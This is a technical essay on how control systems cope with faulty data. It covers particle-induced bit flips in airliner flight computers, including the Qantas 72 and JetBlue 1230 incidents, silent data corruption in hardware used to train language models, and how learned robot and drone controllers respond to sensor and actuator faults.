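Handing control to the pilot works only if the pilot can work out the aircraft's state from the remaining instruments in time. At Hill, only seven seconds passed between the first caution and the ejection. The pilot also could not bypass the control law, which still used the false air data to turn his stick movements into surface movements. In the board's simulator tests, more forceful attempts to keep control made the departures more violent. Both lunar landers and aircraft that cannot fly stably without a controller need an automatic fallback.

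There is also a good case for automatic recovery on an airliner in steady cruise when the outage is short. The BEA notes that ice crystals usually disable a pitot tube for only one or two minutes. A computer could hold pitch attitude and thrust for that long using sensors that ice cannot reach, without startling a pilot into a large control input. However, the computer would have to establish that the apparent loss of airspeed was a sensor error. If the aircraft were really slowing down, holding its pitch and thrust could take it closer to a stall.

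Pilots have the advantage when the designers didn't foresee the failure. The crew near Pamplona recovered by switching off an air-data unit after the computers had accepted its false vane reading. It is hard to compare the two approaches fairly from accident reports, because they include many handovers that went wrong and few that crews handled easily. They also leave out brief sensor failures that a computer covered without anyone noticing.

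A reasonable compromise for airliners is for the computer to immediately hold attitude and thrust, show the crew which measurement is missing, and let them take over whenever they choose. Designers would have to test this with both real and falsely indicated losses of speed, because the computer may be unable to distinguish them.

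## Errors that arise in the computer

A reading can be correct when it leaves the sensor but wrong by the time the control law uses it, because the computer has changed a stored number or made a mistake in a calculation. At airliner altitudes, a single subatomic particle can cause such an error.

### How a particle flips a bit

Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, collide with the upper atmosphere and release showers of other particles. Of these, neutrons matter most to aircraft electronics because they have no electric charge and pass easily through the aircraft's skin. According to *In-flight upset* (2011), an accident report by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, about 5,600 high-energy neutrons cross each square centimetre every hour at 40,000 feet and 45 degrees latitude. That is roughly 300 times as many as on the ground.

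Nearly all of them pass through a chip without effect. Occasionally one hits the nucleus of an atom in the silicon, and the collision leaves a trail of electric charge. A typical memory cell stores a bit, a 0 or a 1, as one of two stable voltages. If enough charge collects in the cell, it switches to the other voltage and holds the wrong value. This usually doesn't damage the cell, and the error disappears when the computer next writes to it.

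Estimates of how often this happens vary widely. For one type of air-data unit, the manufacturer calculated one flip about every 51,000 hours. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with three units each, flying 4,500 hours a year, would have about 265 flips a year. But a 1993 test of similar memory chips suggested one flip every 75 days, or 1,800 hours, in continuous flight at 45,000 feet near the poles. There are more neutrons there, but probably not enough to explain the whole difference. The ATSB notes that sensitivity can vary tenfold between batches of the same chip.

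The size of the error depends on which bit flips. In the format that these units use for angle of attack, each bit is worth twice as much as the next. Eight of the bits are worth 45, 22.5, 11.25, 5.625, 2.813, 1.406, 0.703 and 0.352 degrees, so an angle of 2.8 degrees is 00001000. Changing one bit gives:

| Value of the flipped bit | Stored number | Angle of attack |
|---|---|---|
| No flip | 00001000 | 2.8 degrees |
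| 0.352 degrees | 00001001 | 3.2 degrees |
| 1.406 degrees | 00001100 | 4.2 degrees |
| 5.625 degrees | 00011000 | 8.4 degrees |
| 45 degrees | 10001000 | 47.8 degrees |

At 230 metres per second, an updraft of 5.6 metres per second would also raise the angle by 1.4 degrees, and such gusts are common. A rise of 5.6 degrees would take an updraft of 23 metres per second, which can occur in a severe thunderstorm. A rise of 45 degrees would take an updraft of 230 metres per second, which is impossible. The smallest errors are therefore mostly harmless and the largest are easy to reject, but intermediate errors can look like a sudden motion of the aircraft or the air.

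A flipped bit in a sensor reading lasts at most a fiftieth of a second if the computer overwrites the reading 50 times a second. A flip in a number that the computer keeps, such as a gain or a gyro's bias correction, can last for the rest of the flight. One flipped bit in a stored bias estimate could start the same kind of rotation as Hitomi's, which came from a false estimate by its filter. A flip in the program's instructions has less predictable effects, but most often makes the computer stop.

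### Protections and their gaps

Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with each number. A simple version, which Richard Hamming published in 1950, has seven positions. Positions 1, 2 and 4 hold check bits, and the other four hold data. Each check bit makes the number of 1s in its group even:

- Check 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7.
- Check 2 covers positions 2, 3, 6 and 7.
- Check 4 covers positions 4, 5, 6 and 7.

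If position 6 flips, checks 2 and 4 fail and check 1 passes. The numbers of the failed checks add up to 6, so the computer flips position 6 back. If positions 3 and 5 both flip, the two changes cancel in check 1, so again only checks 2 and 4 fail. The computer then flips position 6, which was right, and the number has three errors instead of two. Practical memories add one more check bit, which detects a double flip without correcting it, but three flips can still go unnoticed. According to the ATSB, about 1% of upsets affect more than one bit.

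This kind of memory also can't help when the processor correctly stores a wrong answer. In 2005, the air-data unit's manufacturer bombarded two versions of the unit with neutrons. The version with error correction failed at a rate equivalent to once in 6,200 hours of flight, and the one without it once in 30,300 hours. The manufacturer ran the second test only once, so this is no reason to think that error correction caused more failures, but it clearly didn't make the unit immune.

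Paired computers can catch calculation errors. Each of the A330's primary flight computers has a command channel and a monitor channel, which have separate processors, memories and power supplies and run software written by separate teams. The command channel calculates how to move the control surfaces, and the monitor channel repeats the calculation. If the results differ by too much for too long, that computer stops controlling the surfaces and another takes over. Because a spare is ready, the system doesn't need to identify which channel is faulty. The comparison misses errors that reach both channels, such as a false reading from outside the computer, and it reacts too late to errors that cause harm before the allowed time runs out.

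With three computers, the majority can outvote one corrupted result without interrupting control, as middle-value voting does for sensors. Voting cannot correct a false input or software error that all three share. Each computer also carries some numbers from one cycle to the next, such as an attitude summed from a gyro. If a bit flips in one of these numbers, that computer stays wrong until it copies the value from the others. If a second computer has a bit flip before then, there may be no majority left.

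Range and rate checks don't need a second computer. A range of −10 to 30 degrees would reject the value of 47.8 in the table, and a limit of 2 degrees between readings would also reject the 8.4. Both checks would accept the 4.2. A tighter rate limit would reject it, but would also reject real changes caused by gusts, much as HAKUTO-R's software rejected a real change in altitude at a cliff.

The computer can also do the calculation twice and compare the answers, which doubles the work but detects a transient error in the processor. The comparison misses a corrupted input that both runs use, and it can miss a permanent defect that produces the same wrong answer each time. Running the second calculation on another processor allows the comparison to detect the defect, but still not the corrupted input.

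### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth pitched down twice because its flight computers accepted false angles of attack from one of three air-data units. The pitch-downs injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew, 12 of them seriously. Most of the injured were hurt in the first pitch-down, and many of them were not wearing seat belts and hit the ceiling.

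The aircraft was cruising at 37,000 feet when the first air-data unit began to send brief false values, or spikes, mixed with correct ones. The flight computers had a filter to deal with false angles of attack, which the ATSB describes in detail:

1. Every 40 milliseconds, the computer reads the angle from all three units and finds the middle value.
2. If units 1 and 2 are both close to the middle value, the computer uses their average and limits how fast it can change.
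3. If either of them is too far from the middle value, the computer ignores both and holds the last good angle for 1.2 seconds.
4. If any unit stays too far off for more than 1 second, the computer rejects its air data for the rest of the flight.
5. At the end of the 1.2 seconds, the computer takes the current average of units 1 and 2 once, without comparing them with the middle value and without limiting the change. It then returns to step 2.

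The last step is safe if the spike has ended or the computer has rejected the unit. But a spike shorter than 1 second avoids rejection, and a second spike can then be present when the 1.2 seconds run out. Airbus reproduced the first pitch-down in a simulator with this sequence:

| Time from the start of the first spike | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Angle the computer used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 50.6 degrees | 2.3 degrees | 2.3 degrees (held) |
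| Less than 1 second | Back to normal | 2.3 degrees | 2.3 degrees (held) |
| 1.2 seconds | 50.6 degrees | 2.3 degrees | 26 degrees |
| About 1.6 seconds | Back to normal | 2.3 degrees | Falling gradually from 26 degrees |

The computers responded to the false angle of 26 degrees as they would to an imminent stall and moved the elevators 10 degrees to push the nose down. Stall protection contributed 4 of those degrees, and a correction for the aircraft's tendency to pitch up at high speed contributed the other 6. The captain immediately pulled back on his sidestick, but this had no effect for about 1.8 seconds. The limit on how fast the angle could change, meant to keep out spikes, kept the false angle high after the spike had ended. The aircraft lost 690 feet in 23 seconds.

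Using the middle value would have blocked the spikes completely. Airbus used the average of units 1 and 2 because the second and third vanes sit close together on the right side of the nose. When the aircraft flies slightly sideways, both can be wrong by a similar amount, which would make the middle value wrong too. Unluckily, averaging also kept the stall protection on. The computers turned it off if the angle they were using went above 30 degrees, but averaging had reduced a reading of 50.6 degrees to 26.

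The command and monitor channels both received the false angles. Because their clocks were not synchronised, they read the spikes at slightly different moments and disagreed. The first computer therefore stopped controlling the elevators, but only after it had moved them. The computer that took over had the same filter. The second pitch-down came 2 minutes 41 seconds after the first. Reproducing it took at least four spikes in succession.

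The spikes themselves were probably real data with the wrong label. At 37,000 feet, the binary number for altitude is the sum of

32,768 + 4,096 + 128 + 8

In a message about angle of attack, the bits in the first two positions are worth 45 and 5.625 degrees, which add up to the 50.625-degree spike on the flight recorder. The recorder did not store the smaller bits. The ATSB found the same pattern in the Mach numbers, where 88% of the spikes matched the altitude at the time. The match is less consistent for angle of attack, since one spike of 50.625 degrees came after the aircraft had started to descend. The unit added a parity bit to each message after the mix-up, so the receiving computers could not detect the error by checking parity.

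Nobody knows why the unit began sending altitudes labelled as angles. The ATSB considered a software bug, a hardware fault, temperature, vibration and radio interference, and judged each of them unlikely. It could neither establish nor exclude a particle strike. A particle that only flipped one bit of an angle would not explain the fault, which continued until the crew shut the unit down. A strike on the part of the processor that matches values with labels would fit better.

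The same unit had done this once before, in 2006, and a different one did it in December 2008. These are the only three known cases in 128 million hours of operation, so it is very unlikely that two of them involved the same unit by chance. The ATSB concluded that this unit probably had a marginal weakness in its hardware. The investigators discussed testing it with neutrons, but the manufacturers thought this was not worthwhile, partly because a more common failure might stop the unit before the rare one appeared.

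Airbus redesigned the filter so that false data from any one of the three units cannot affect it (ATSB, 2011). Before that, the filter had flown for 28 million hours with only one such accident, so even long service had given little warning of the flaw. In December 2008, the crew followed a new procedure and switched off the unit's air data after 28 seconds.

### JetBlue flight 1230

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down in cruise without a command from its pilots. The aircraft lost about 100 feet in smooth air, and 18 passengers and four cabin crew had minor injuries, according to the preliminary report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), as summarised in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*. The crew diverted to Tampa.

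The suspected components were the two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs), which calculate the movements of those control surfaces. According to the preliminary notice in BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, the aircraft pitched down for four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, probably during a switchover between ELACs. AirlineGeeks' *A320’s Sudden Descent Linked to Faulty Computer* (2025) cites a service report to the regulator that recorded a malfunction of the second ELAC, which technicians replaced. If both accounts are right, the aircraft pitched down while its computers were responding to an error, as the F-35 at Hill lost control while its software was switching between sources.

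In late November, Airbus announced that intense solar radiation may corrupt data that the A320's flight controls need. European and US regulators issued emergency directives requiring airlines to modify affected A320-family aircraft before further passenger flights. For most of these aircraft, the modification meant going back to an earlier version of the ELAC software. Flying's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* reports that about 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected and that fewer than 100 still needed the modification when the article appeared.

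The NTSB's preliminary report, published on 29 January 2026, cites an Airbus assessment that identified a concern with the design of the ELAC software as a possible contributor to the incident. Investigators sent the ELACs to their manufacturer, Thales, for examination. The NTSB has not published a probable cause.

The Sun was probably not responsible. Solar activity was unremarkable that day, and Clive Dyer of the University of Surrey, who studies how radiation affects aircraft electronics, told Space.com that a cosmic ray from outside the solar system was a more likely cause. Such particles arrive all the time, and a single one can flip a bit.

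A particle and a software flaw could both have played a part. Going back to earlier software doesn't reduce the number of neutrons that hit the computer, so it can help only if the earlier version handles the errors they cause better. But the regulators ordered the change as a precaution, before anyone had established what happened, so the order is weak evidence about the cause. Nobody has shown publicly that a particle struck either ELAC.

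### Silent data corruption in AI hardware

A neutron usually causes one error and leaves the chip intact. A chip with a manufacturing defect can produce errors repeatedly, often only at certain temperatures or under heavy load. When hardware gives a wrong result without an error signal, engineers call it silent data corruption. It has become a practical problem for companies that train large language models, because they run thousands of processors for months.

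*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites figures from Meta and Google. Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions to silent data corruption during 54 days of training Llama 3. It used about 16,000 processors, so this is one interruption for every 3.5 million processor-hours, counting only the cases that Meta found. Google estimated that silent data corruption occurred every week or two while it trained Gemini.

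To see what such errors do, Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's hardware tests, paired each with a healthy machine, and trained the same model on both. They fixed the order of every operation so that healthy machines gave bit-for-bit identical results and any difference came from the faulty hardware. In one experiment, they compared the output of each part of the model and replaced wrong values before they could spread. In another, they compared the gradients, the numbers that determine how training adjusts the model's weights.

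The machines differed enormously:

| Machine | Wrong values in one part of the network (attention, forward pass) | Largest error in the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1 in 35 | 5.1% |
| 10 | 1 in 210 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1 in 65,000 | 3.7% |
| 14 | 1 in 15 billion | 3.7% |

Machine 14 seems almost healthy in one column and among the worst in the other. This is probably because the first experiment constantly paused the processors to check for errors by comparing values, and the lighter load made errors rarer.

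The errors also came in bursts. When the researchers let them accumulate while training models from scratch, machine 13 made no mistakes for 450 steps, and then its model's weights began to drift away from the correct ones. The training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its data, stayed nearly identical on all the machines, so an engineer who watched only the loss would not have noticed the errors.

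Most of this drift did no measurable harm. Ma and colleagues also used the machines to fine-tune an existing model on question-answering tasks. These models usually scored about as well as those from healthy machines, and their answers differed no more than those of a model trained on the same data in a different order. The exception was machine 6, where the loss on one task jumped near the end of training. The finished model got every answer wrong, while the healthy machine's model scored 91%. On other machines, the loss made similar jumps in the middle of training but recovered.

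All 15 machines had already failed a test, so these results don't show how common faulty machines are. Each machine also did all the computation for its model, whereas in a large training run its errors would mix with correct results from thousands of other machines.

In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026) studied intermittent errors in language models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They observed brief jumps in the loss and gradients, lasting changes in the weights, and invalid numbers that spread through the calculation. When their detector finds signs of a harmful update, the computer repeats the latest training step. This worked well against intermittent errors, which are unlikely to recur in the same way. A persistent defect could spoil the second attempt too, unless a different processor runs the step.

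### Checksums on matrix products

Neural networks spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices, and there is a cheap way to check the result without repeating the whole multiplication. Suppose that C = AB, and let w be a column of ones, so that Cw gives the sum of each row of C. If the multiplication is right, then

Cw = A(Bw)

Take A with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The product C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), which add up to 41 and 93. The check adds up the rows of B first, which gives 11 and 15, and multiplies A by those:

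1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41

3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93

If a faulty processor calculates 54 instead of 50, the second row of C adds up to 97 instead of 93, and the check fails. A similar check on the columns shows that the second column is also 4 too high, so the computer can locate the error and correct it. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices takes about 69 billion multiplications, and the row check adds about 34 million, or 0.05% more.

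The difficulty is rounding. Computers round each result to a limited number of digits, so the two sides rarely match exactly even on healthy hardware. Ma and colleagues therefore counted a discrepancy as an error only if it exceeded

k × u × ‖A‖ × ‖B‖

where k is the number of terms in each sum, u is the relative rounding error, and ‖A‖ is the largest row sum of A, ignoring minus signs. This limit can be very generous. If both matrices are 4,096 by 4,096 and every entry is randomly +1 or −1, a typical entry of C is about 64 in size. With 32-bit numbers, the limit is 8,192, so an error 100 times as large as a typical entry would pass.

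In their tests, the check flagged errors frequently on one faulty machine, machine 14, and few or none on the others. Besides the generous limit, they suggest two reasons it flagged so few. The extra work of checking may have reduced the load that brings out the errors, and some errors may have arisen outside the matrix multiplications. With the 16-bit numbers common in AI training, the assumptions behind the limit no longer hold, and the check raised false alarms on healthy machines.

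One paper concludes that repeating the calculation may be the most reliable test. At each training step, one spare machine could repeat the work of a different machine and compare the gradients. In a group of 1,000 machines, this would add only 0.1% to the hardware, but each machine would be checked only once every 1,000 steps. That may be acceptable in training, where engineers can go back to an earlier copy of the model, but a flight controller can't cancel a command it has already sent to the elevator.

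### When a corrupted output looks like a response

In a neural network, one flipped bit can change a number far more than in the angle-of-attack example. Networks usually store a number as a fraction multiplied by a power of two, with some bits for the fraction and others for the power. In a common 16-bit format, flipping the highest bit of the power turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, while flipping the lowest bit of the fraction turns it into 0.504.

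Even the enormous error may be invisible in the output. Suppose a network controls an elevator that can move 10 degrees each way. Designers often end such a network with a function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, and multiply the result by 10. If the corrupted number reaches that function, the output is a full 10 degrees. A range check on the output would accept this because it is a legal command. A well-trained network should give the same command to recover from a real stall.

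Within a fraction of a second, the aircraft starts to pitch violently, and its sensors correctly measure the motion. Anyone who looks only at the later readings could conclude that the network had responded to a gust. The order of events can help distinguish the two cases, because a real gust affects the sensor readings before the network issues its command.

A more direct test is to save the network's inputs and run them again on another processor. If the network has no random elements and was responding to something in its inputs, it should give the same command, apart from small rounding differences. If the second command is small, the first was probably a computing error. The test also needs a copy of any data the network stores from earlier moments, since corrupted data there would affect both runs. A corrupted weight would affect both runs too if the processors loaded it from the same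 file, so engineers also need to compare the weights with a trusted copy.

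## Learned controllers and the confusion of faults with changed conditions

A learned controller, which engineers call a policy, is usually a neural network that calculates commands from observations. It can give a wrong command even when its hardware works perfectly, because its training did not prepare it for the observations it receives. Some policies also estimate hidden conditions such as wind, a heavy load or a weak motor, and a faulty sensor can make them compensate for a condition that does not exist.

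### How a policy learns to infer hidden conditions

In reinforcement learning, a computer tries out commands, usually in a simulation, scores the results with a formula called the reward, and adjusts the network to make high-scoring commands more likely. Saj, Vemuri and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy to hold a 31.5-gram quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) at a fixed point. They simulated 8,192 drones at once, in episodes of up to five seconds. Each step earned 4 points, minus penalties. One penalty was 30 times the square of the position error in metres, so a drone 10 centimetres off lost 0.3 points. The penalty for straying more than 60 centimetres was 100 points.

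A policy trained in an ideal simulation often fails on a real vehicle, because the real mass, motors and air are different. The usual remedy is domain randomisation, which varies these conditions between training episodes. Saj and colleagues applied random forces of up to 0.1 newtons along each axis, about a third of the drone's weight. A policy that has no information about the force has to learn one compromise for all the forces it might meet. With this policy, the real drone had a typical position error of 11.1 centimetres without any load, compared with 7.4 for a policy trained without disturbances. It also oscillated so badly that the team did not test it with heavier loads.

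An adaptive policy instead estimates the force during flight. Saj and colleagues first trained a policy that received the true force and moment from the simulator. They then used about 60,000 simulated flights to train a second network to predict these values from recent motion, commands and motor signals. At 50 observations a second, its memory of 64 observations covers 1.3 seconds. The underlying relation is

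unexplained force = mass × acceleration − rotor thrust − weight

Several causes can produce the same unexplained force. In hover, each motor on this drone supports 0.077 newtons of weight. If one motor gives 10% less thrust than its signal implies, the loss equals the weight of a 0.8-gram load hanging under that rotor. The policy should drive the motor harder in either case, so it can compensate without identifying the cause, but the motor needs replacing only if it is weak. The two causes would become distinguishable at higher thrust, because the motor's shortfall grows while the load's weight stays the same.

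### A wind that does not exist

Suppose a similar drone feeds its accelerometer readings directly to the network, whereas the network Saj and colleagues built receives position, attitude and speed from a Kalman filter. The rotors push only along the drone's own vertical axis, so in still air gravity and the drone's acceleration cancel in the sideways reading, even when the drone tilts. A nonzero sideways reading therefore normally means that something else, such as wind, is pushing the drone.

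The accelerometer now reads 0.5 m/s² to the right. If training included wind but no sensor bias, the network infers a force of

0.0315 × 0.5 = 0.016 newtons

and the policy tilts the drone 2.9 degrees to the left to oppose it. If the wind is real, the drone stays where it is. If the air is still and the accelerometer is biased, the drone accelerates to the left at 0.5 m/s² and travels a metre in two seconds. The tilt does not change the sideways reading in either case, so the network goes on inferring the same wind.

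A position sensor limits how far the drone drifts. If the policy also commands 5 m/s² of acceleration back towards the target for each metre of error, the drone stops 10 centimetres to the left of the target. It is then level and stationary, which would be impossible in a real sideways wind. The readings therefore contain enough information to separate wind from bias, but training did not require the network to learn the difference.

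Adding biased sensors to the training does not fully solve the problem. Suppose that wind and bias both vary around zero with normal distributions, and let σ stand for the typical size of each. The best estimate from the accelerometer alone is then

wind = reading × σ(wind)² / (σ(wind)² + σ(bias)²)

With a typical wind effect of 1 m/s² and no bias in training, the network attributes all 0.5 m/s² of the accelerometer reading to wind. With a typical training bias of 0.5 m/s², it attributes 0.4 m/s² to wind, and with a bias of 1 m/s², 0.25 m/s². Training with bias therefore reduces the response to real wind by the same fraction as the response to false wind. To tell them apart better, the network has to learn to combine the accelerometer reading with the position and tilt.

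Some sensor errors do no harm when the policy responds to them as if they were wind. If the attitude reading shows level flight while the drone leans 3 degrees to the right, the drone accelerates to the right as if wind were pushing it. The policy tilts the drone until the reading shows a 3-degree lean to the left, at which point the drone is actually level. If the drone then turned to face the opposite way, the same error would look like wind from the opposite direction, which would be a useful clue that the sensor is at fault.

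### Estimating faults and subtracting them

One way to protect a policy is to remove the fault before it reaches the network. Wafi (2026), in *Learning-Oriented Fault-Tolerant Control for UAVs with Time-Varying Fault Estimation*, does this with an observer that estimates faults as extra states. Wafi's system then calculates

corrected reading = reading − estimated sensor fault

corrected command = command − estimated actuator fault

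The policy never receives the fault estimates. Wafi trained it on a simulated quadrotor without faults to control only yaw, then also used it for roll and pitch.

In the first two tests, four actuators developed faults, either all at 50 seconds or one after another. In the third, two actuator faults began at 50 seconds, and two sensor faults followed at 60 and 70 seconds. Wafi's plots show closer tracking with the corrections than without them. All the tests were simulations, and Wafi plans to repeat them on a real drone.

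The sensor-fault result is weaker than it appears. For each scenario, Wafi assigned the observer's four fault channels to actuators or sensors in advance, so the observer did not have to determine which kind of component had failed. Wafi also gives a test for whether the faults are separable, and the linear model fails it for a constant error in any of its four measurements (height, roll, pitch and yaw). As in the earlier example of a quantity that never changes by itself, a constant true value and a constant bias look the same. The simulated sensor faults also began suddenly, which gave the observer information that a slow drift would not.

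Wind causes a similar ambiguity because a steady twisting force from the air enters the equations in the same way as an actuator fault. The observer would report a bad actuator, but the corrected command would still oppose the wind properly.

### Predicting unexplained forces on a real drone

Saj and colleagues tested their force predictor on hardware, with weights attached to the centre of the drone. The table gives the typical position error in centimetres, with each load as a share of the drone's mass:

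| Policy | No load | 7.5% | 15% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without disturbances | 7.4 | 8.9 | 10.1 | 16.0 |
| Adaptive, using the calculated true load | 3.8 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| Adaptive, using the predictor | 2.4 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 3.0 |

Surprisingly, the predictor usually did better than the calculated load. Saj and colleagues suggest that the calculated values contained small errors in the weight and its placement, and that the simulation did not quite match the real drone. The prediction partly compensated for both problems. This is good for control, but it means the policy can fly well with a physically inaccurate estimate. When the drone carried a swinging 4.7-gram load, the average estimate ranged from 3.4 to 4.7 grams.

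These tests included added loads but no deliberate sensor or motor faults. The sensor noise in training averaged zero, so the network was never trained on a constant bias. Saj and colleagues warn that uneven motor wear could make the predictions less accurate, because the network estimates thrust from the motor signals.

Their calibration could also hide a bias. They used three short flights to find the predictor's constant offset on the real drone, then subtracted it. Any steady sensor error during those flights would become part of the offset, much as moisture became part of the B-2's calibration. A separate correction raises or lowers the estimated vertical force until the measured height matches the target. If the height sensor reads 5 centimetres too high, this correction leaves the drone 5 centimetres too low.

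### Using the true fault only in training

In *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL*, Castan and Olivarez-Mendez (2026) give the fault information to the value function, a network that predicts how much reward the policy will collect but does not control the robot. When the policy does better than predicted, training makes its recent commands more likely. Because the value function is used only during training, it can use information that no sensor on the robot provides.

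This comparison is fairer when the value function receives the true fault. Suppose a healthy robot normally scores 100 and one with four dead thrusters scores 20. If the damaged robot scores 30, its commands were good. Without fault information, the value function might predict 60, and training would discourage those commands, whereas with the true fault it predicts 20 and training encourages them.

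Castan and Olivarez-Mendez simulated a floating robot with eight thrusters and a reaction wheel, which had to reach a point on a flat plane and stay within 5 centimetres of it. With four faulty thrusters of mixed types, their policy succeeded in 70.2% of episodes. A basic policy managed 4.8%, and one that received the true fault during operation managed 82.4%. Success depended heavily on the type of fault:

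| Fault in four thrusters | Fault information only in training | True fault available in operation |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced thrust | 96.2% | 98.8% |
| Stuck open | 72.7% | 84.8% |
| No thrust | 52.2% | 80.1% |

A version of the policy without memory still succeeded in 66.4% of episodes with mixed faults, so most of the improvement did not require inferring the fault from past observations. This version apparently learned a way of steering that works with many combinations of thrusters, and it could still react to errors in position and speed.

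The value function's share of the improvement is less clear. Castan and Olivarez-Mendez say in one place that the basic policy was trained without failures and in another that it was trained with them. If it was trained without them, part of the difference comes from the training. Their explanation has other support, since policies with memory that were trained with failures but had an ordinary value function succeeded at most 4.0% of the time. A policy without memory trained in the same way would be a cleaner comparison.

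The experiment included only thruster faults and took place entirely in simulation. The observations of position, speed and rotation were always correct.

### Policies with corrupted observations

Sensor errors can make an otherwise good policy fail. *When Black-Box Robot Policies Fail* (2026) examines a policy that can control several types of walking robot. A four-legged robot failed to walk in any of the 16 episodes when its yaw gyro had a bias of 0.3 radians per second (17 degrees per second).

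Vision-language-action models are large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, so they have more kinds of input that can go wrong. *Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs* (2026) reports that electronic noise, dead pixels, dirt on the lens and similar artefacts cut their success rate from 90% to as little as 2%.

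*Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared how missing and frozen camera images affect robots. Success rates could be similarly low, but the robots failed in different ways. Frozen images led to more extreme joint movements, perhaps because the policy never sees the arm move and so repeats its command. When the image went black after the gripper had closed, the robot was more likely to drop the object. In trials on a real robot, some successful attempts also included unintended contact, so the success rate alone does not measure all of the danger.

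Errors in a robot's readings of its own position affect some models much more than others. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) added errors of 5 centimetres and 8 degrees to the readings of the hand's position and orientation. The first command from π0.5 changed no more than it does through the model's own randomness. The success rate of X-VLA fell by about 20 percentage points, because it plans its movements from the measured hand position. π0.5 is robust to this error mainly because it makes little use of the reading. That may change when the camera fails, since Suh and colleagues found that body-position readings partly made up for missing images of the robot.

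*PredVLA* (2026) found the opposite weakness in a much smaller model. Replacing a quarter of the body-position readings with readings from an unrelated episode cut success by about 4 to 6 points on two groups of tasks and by 50 on a third. Replacing half of the visual observations changed success by less than 5 points on all three.

A delay is harder to recognise because every reading was correct when the sensor took it. A position reading that is 0.1 seconds old is 10 centimetres behind when a drone is moving at 1 metre per second, but accurate when the drone is hovering. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a software library for testing policies, therefore treats delayed observations separately from noise, bias and missing readings. It also tests delayed actions and changes in the control rate.

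### Tolerating an error without identifying it

Many developers respond to these problems by training on corrupted observations. *RobustVLA* (2025) searches for the most harmful disturbances and trains the model to give nearly the same action with and without them:

action(observation + disturbance) ≈ action(observation)

Training a policy to ignore a disturbance works well if the disturbance carries no useful information, as with specks of noise in a picture. It is riskier with position readings, because a policy that learns to ignore errors of 2 centimetres in a single reading will also ignore real movements of 2 centimetres unless another sensor shows them.

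Restoring damaged images has a similar limitation. *Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs* trains a separate network to clean a damaged image before the policy receives it. This brought success close to normal, but restoration alone does not alert the operator to a failing camera. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) compares constant restoration with restoration only when an image fails a quality check. This check is a simple fault detector and could also trigger a warning.

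A learned controller that often succeeds with corrupted observations may still be unable to isolate a fault. It may succeed because it tolerates the error, ignores the sensor, or has learned a cautious way of moving that suits many conditions.

### Whether a policy still needs a fault detector

Castan and Olivarez-Mendez argue that a policy trained directly on failures avoids the weaknesses of a separate fault detector. A conventional detector needs a recognisable pattern for each combination of faults. Eight thrusters with three types of fault, and at most four faulty at once, give 7,459 combinations, not counting differences in severity. A policy can respond to all of them without identifying which one has occurred. It also avoids the risk that a detector identifies the wrong thruster as faulty and makes the controller compensate for a fault that isn't there.

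A policy that received a readable estimate of the thruster faults from a trained network had a success rate 11 percentage points lower than the best policy. About half of this difference probably came from the change in network design, because a version with the same design but no training for the estimator was already 6 points lower. The estimate reduces performance only if the policy uses it, so a separate detector that only informs the operator would leave the policy's performance unchanged.

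The main objection is that good performance with known faults does not show how a controller will handle others. Marquis and Farhood (2026), in *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies on simulated aircraft with the rudder or an aileron stuck at a fixed angle. With a stuck rudder, a standard network strayed at most 36.83 metres from its path. When the rudder instead jumped between angles, a pattern missing from the training, the worst error rose to 159.91 metres. The network received the rudder's condition at every step, so a perfect fault detector would not have prevented this error. Two networks that used the same information to adjust their internal calculations stayed within 30 metres.

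Testing on faults that training left out is therefore more informative. *CAPABLE* (2026) tests a learned correction for robot arms on failures of joints that never failed in training. Engineers can also calculate some limits in advance. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) gives a method for calculating how far the errors in a policy's observations can depart from those assumed before its expected performance falls below a chosen level. A designer then knows how much error is acceptable, but the vehicle still needs a way to detect when a sensor's error exceeds that limit.

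A correction that learns during operation can help with unexpected faults. In *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery*, Jayasinghe, Gontero and colleagues (2026) left a trained policy unchanged and added a limited correction based on the difference between expected and measured joint motion. On a simulated humanoid with weakened actuators, the correction raised the average score from 8,168 to 13,981, compared with 11,620 for a policy trained with faults, though scores varied widely between runs. If the correction stays active for a long time, the robot or its surroundings have probably changed, so it can also serve as a crude alarm. Jayasinghe and colleagues did not test sensor faults. A biased joint sensor would produce the same kind of difference as a weak actuator, so the correction could push a healthy joint away from its proper position.

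The evidence for end-to-end training comes mostly from actuator faults, which are easier to correct than sensor faults. A weak thruster changes the robot's motion, and working sensors measure the change, so the policy can correct for it without identifying the cause. A sensor fault corrupts the measurements the policy needs to detect its errors. No hardware test has shown that any of the three main designs can handle a sensor fault.

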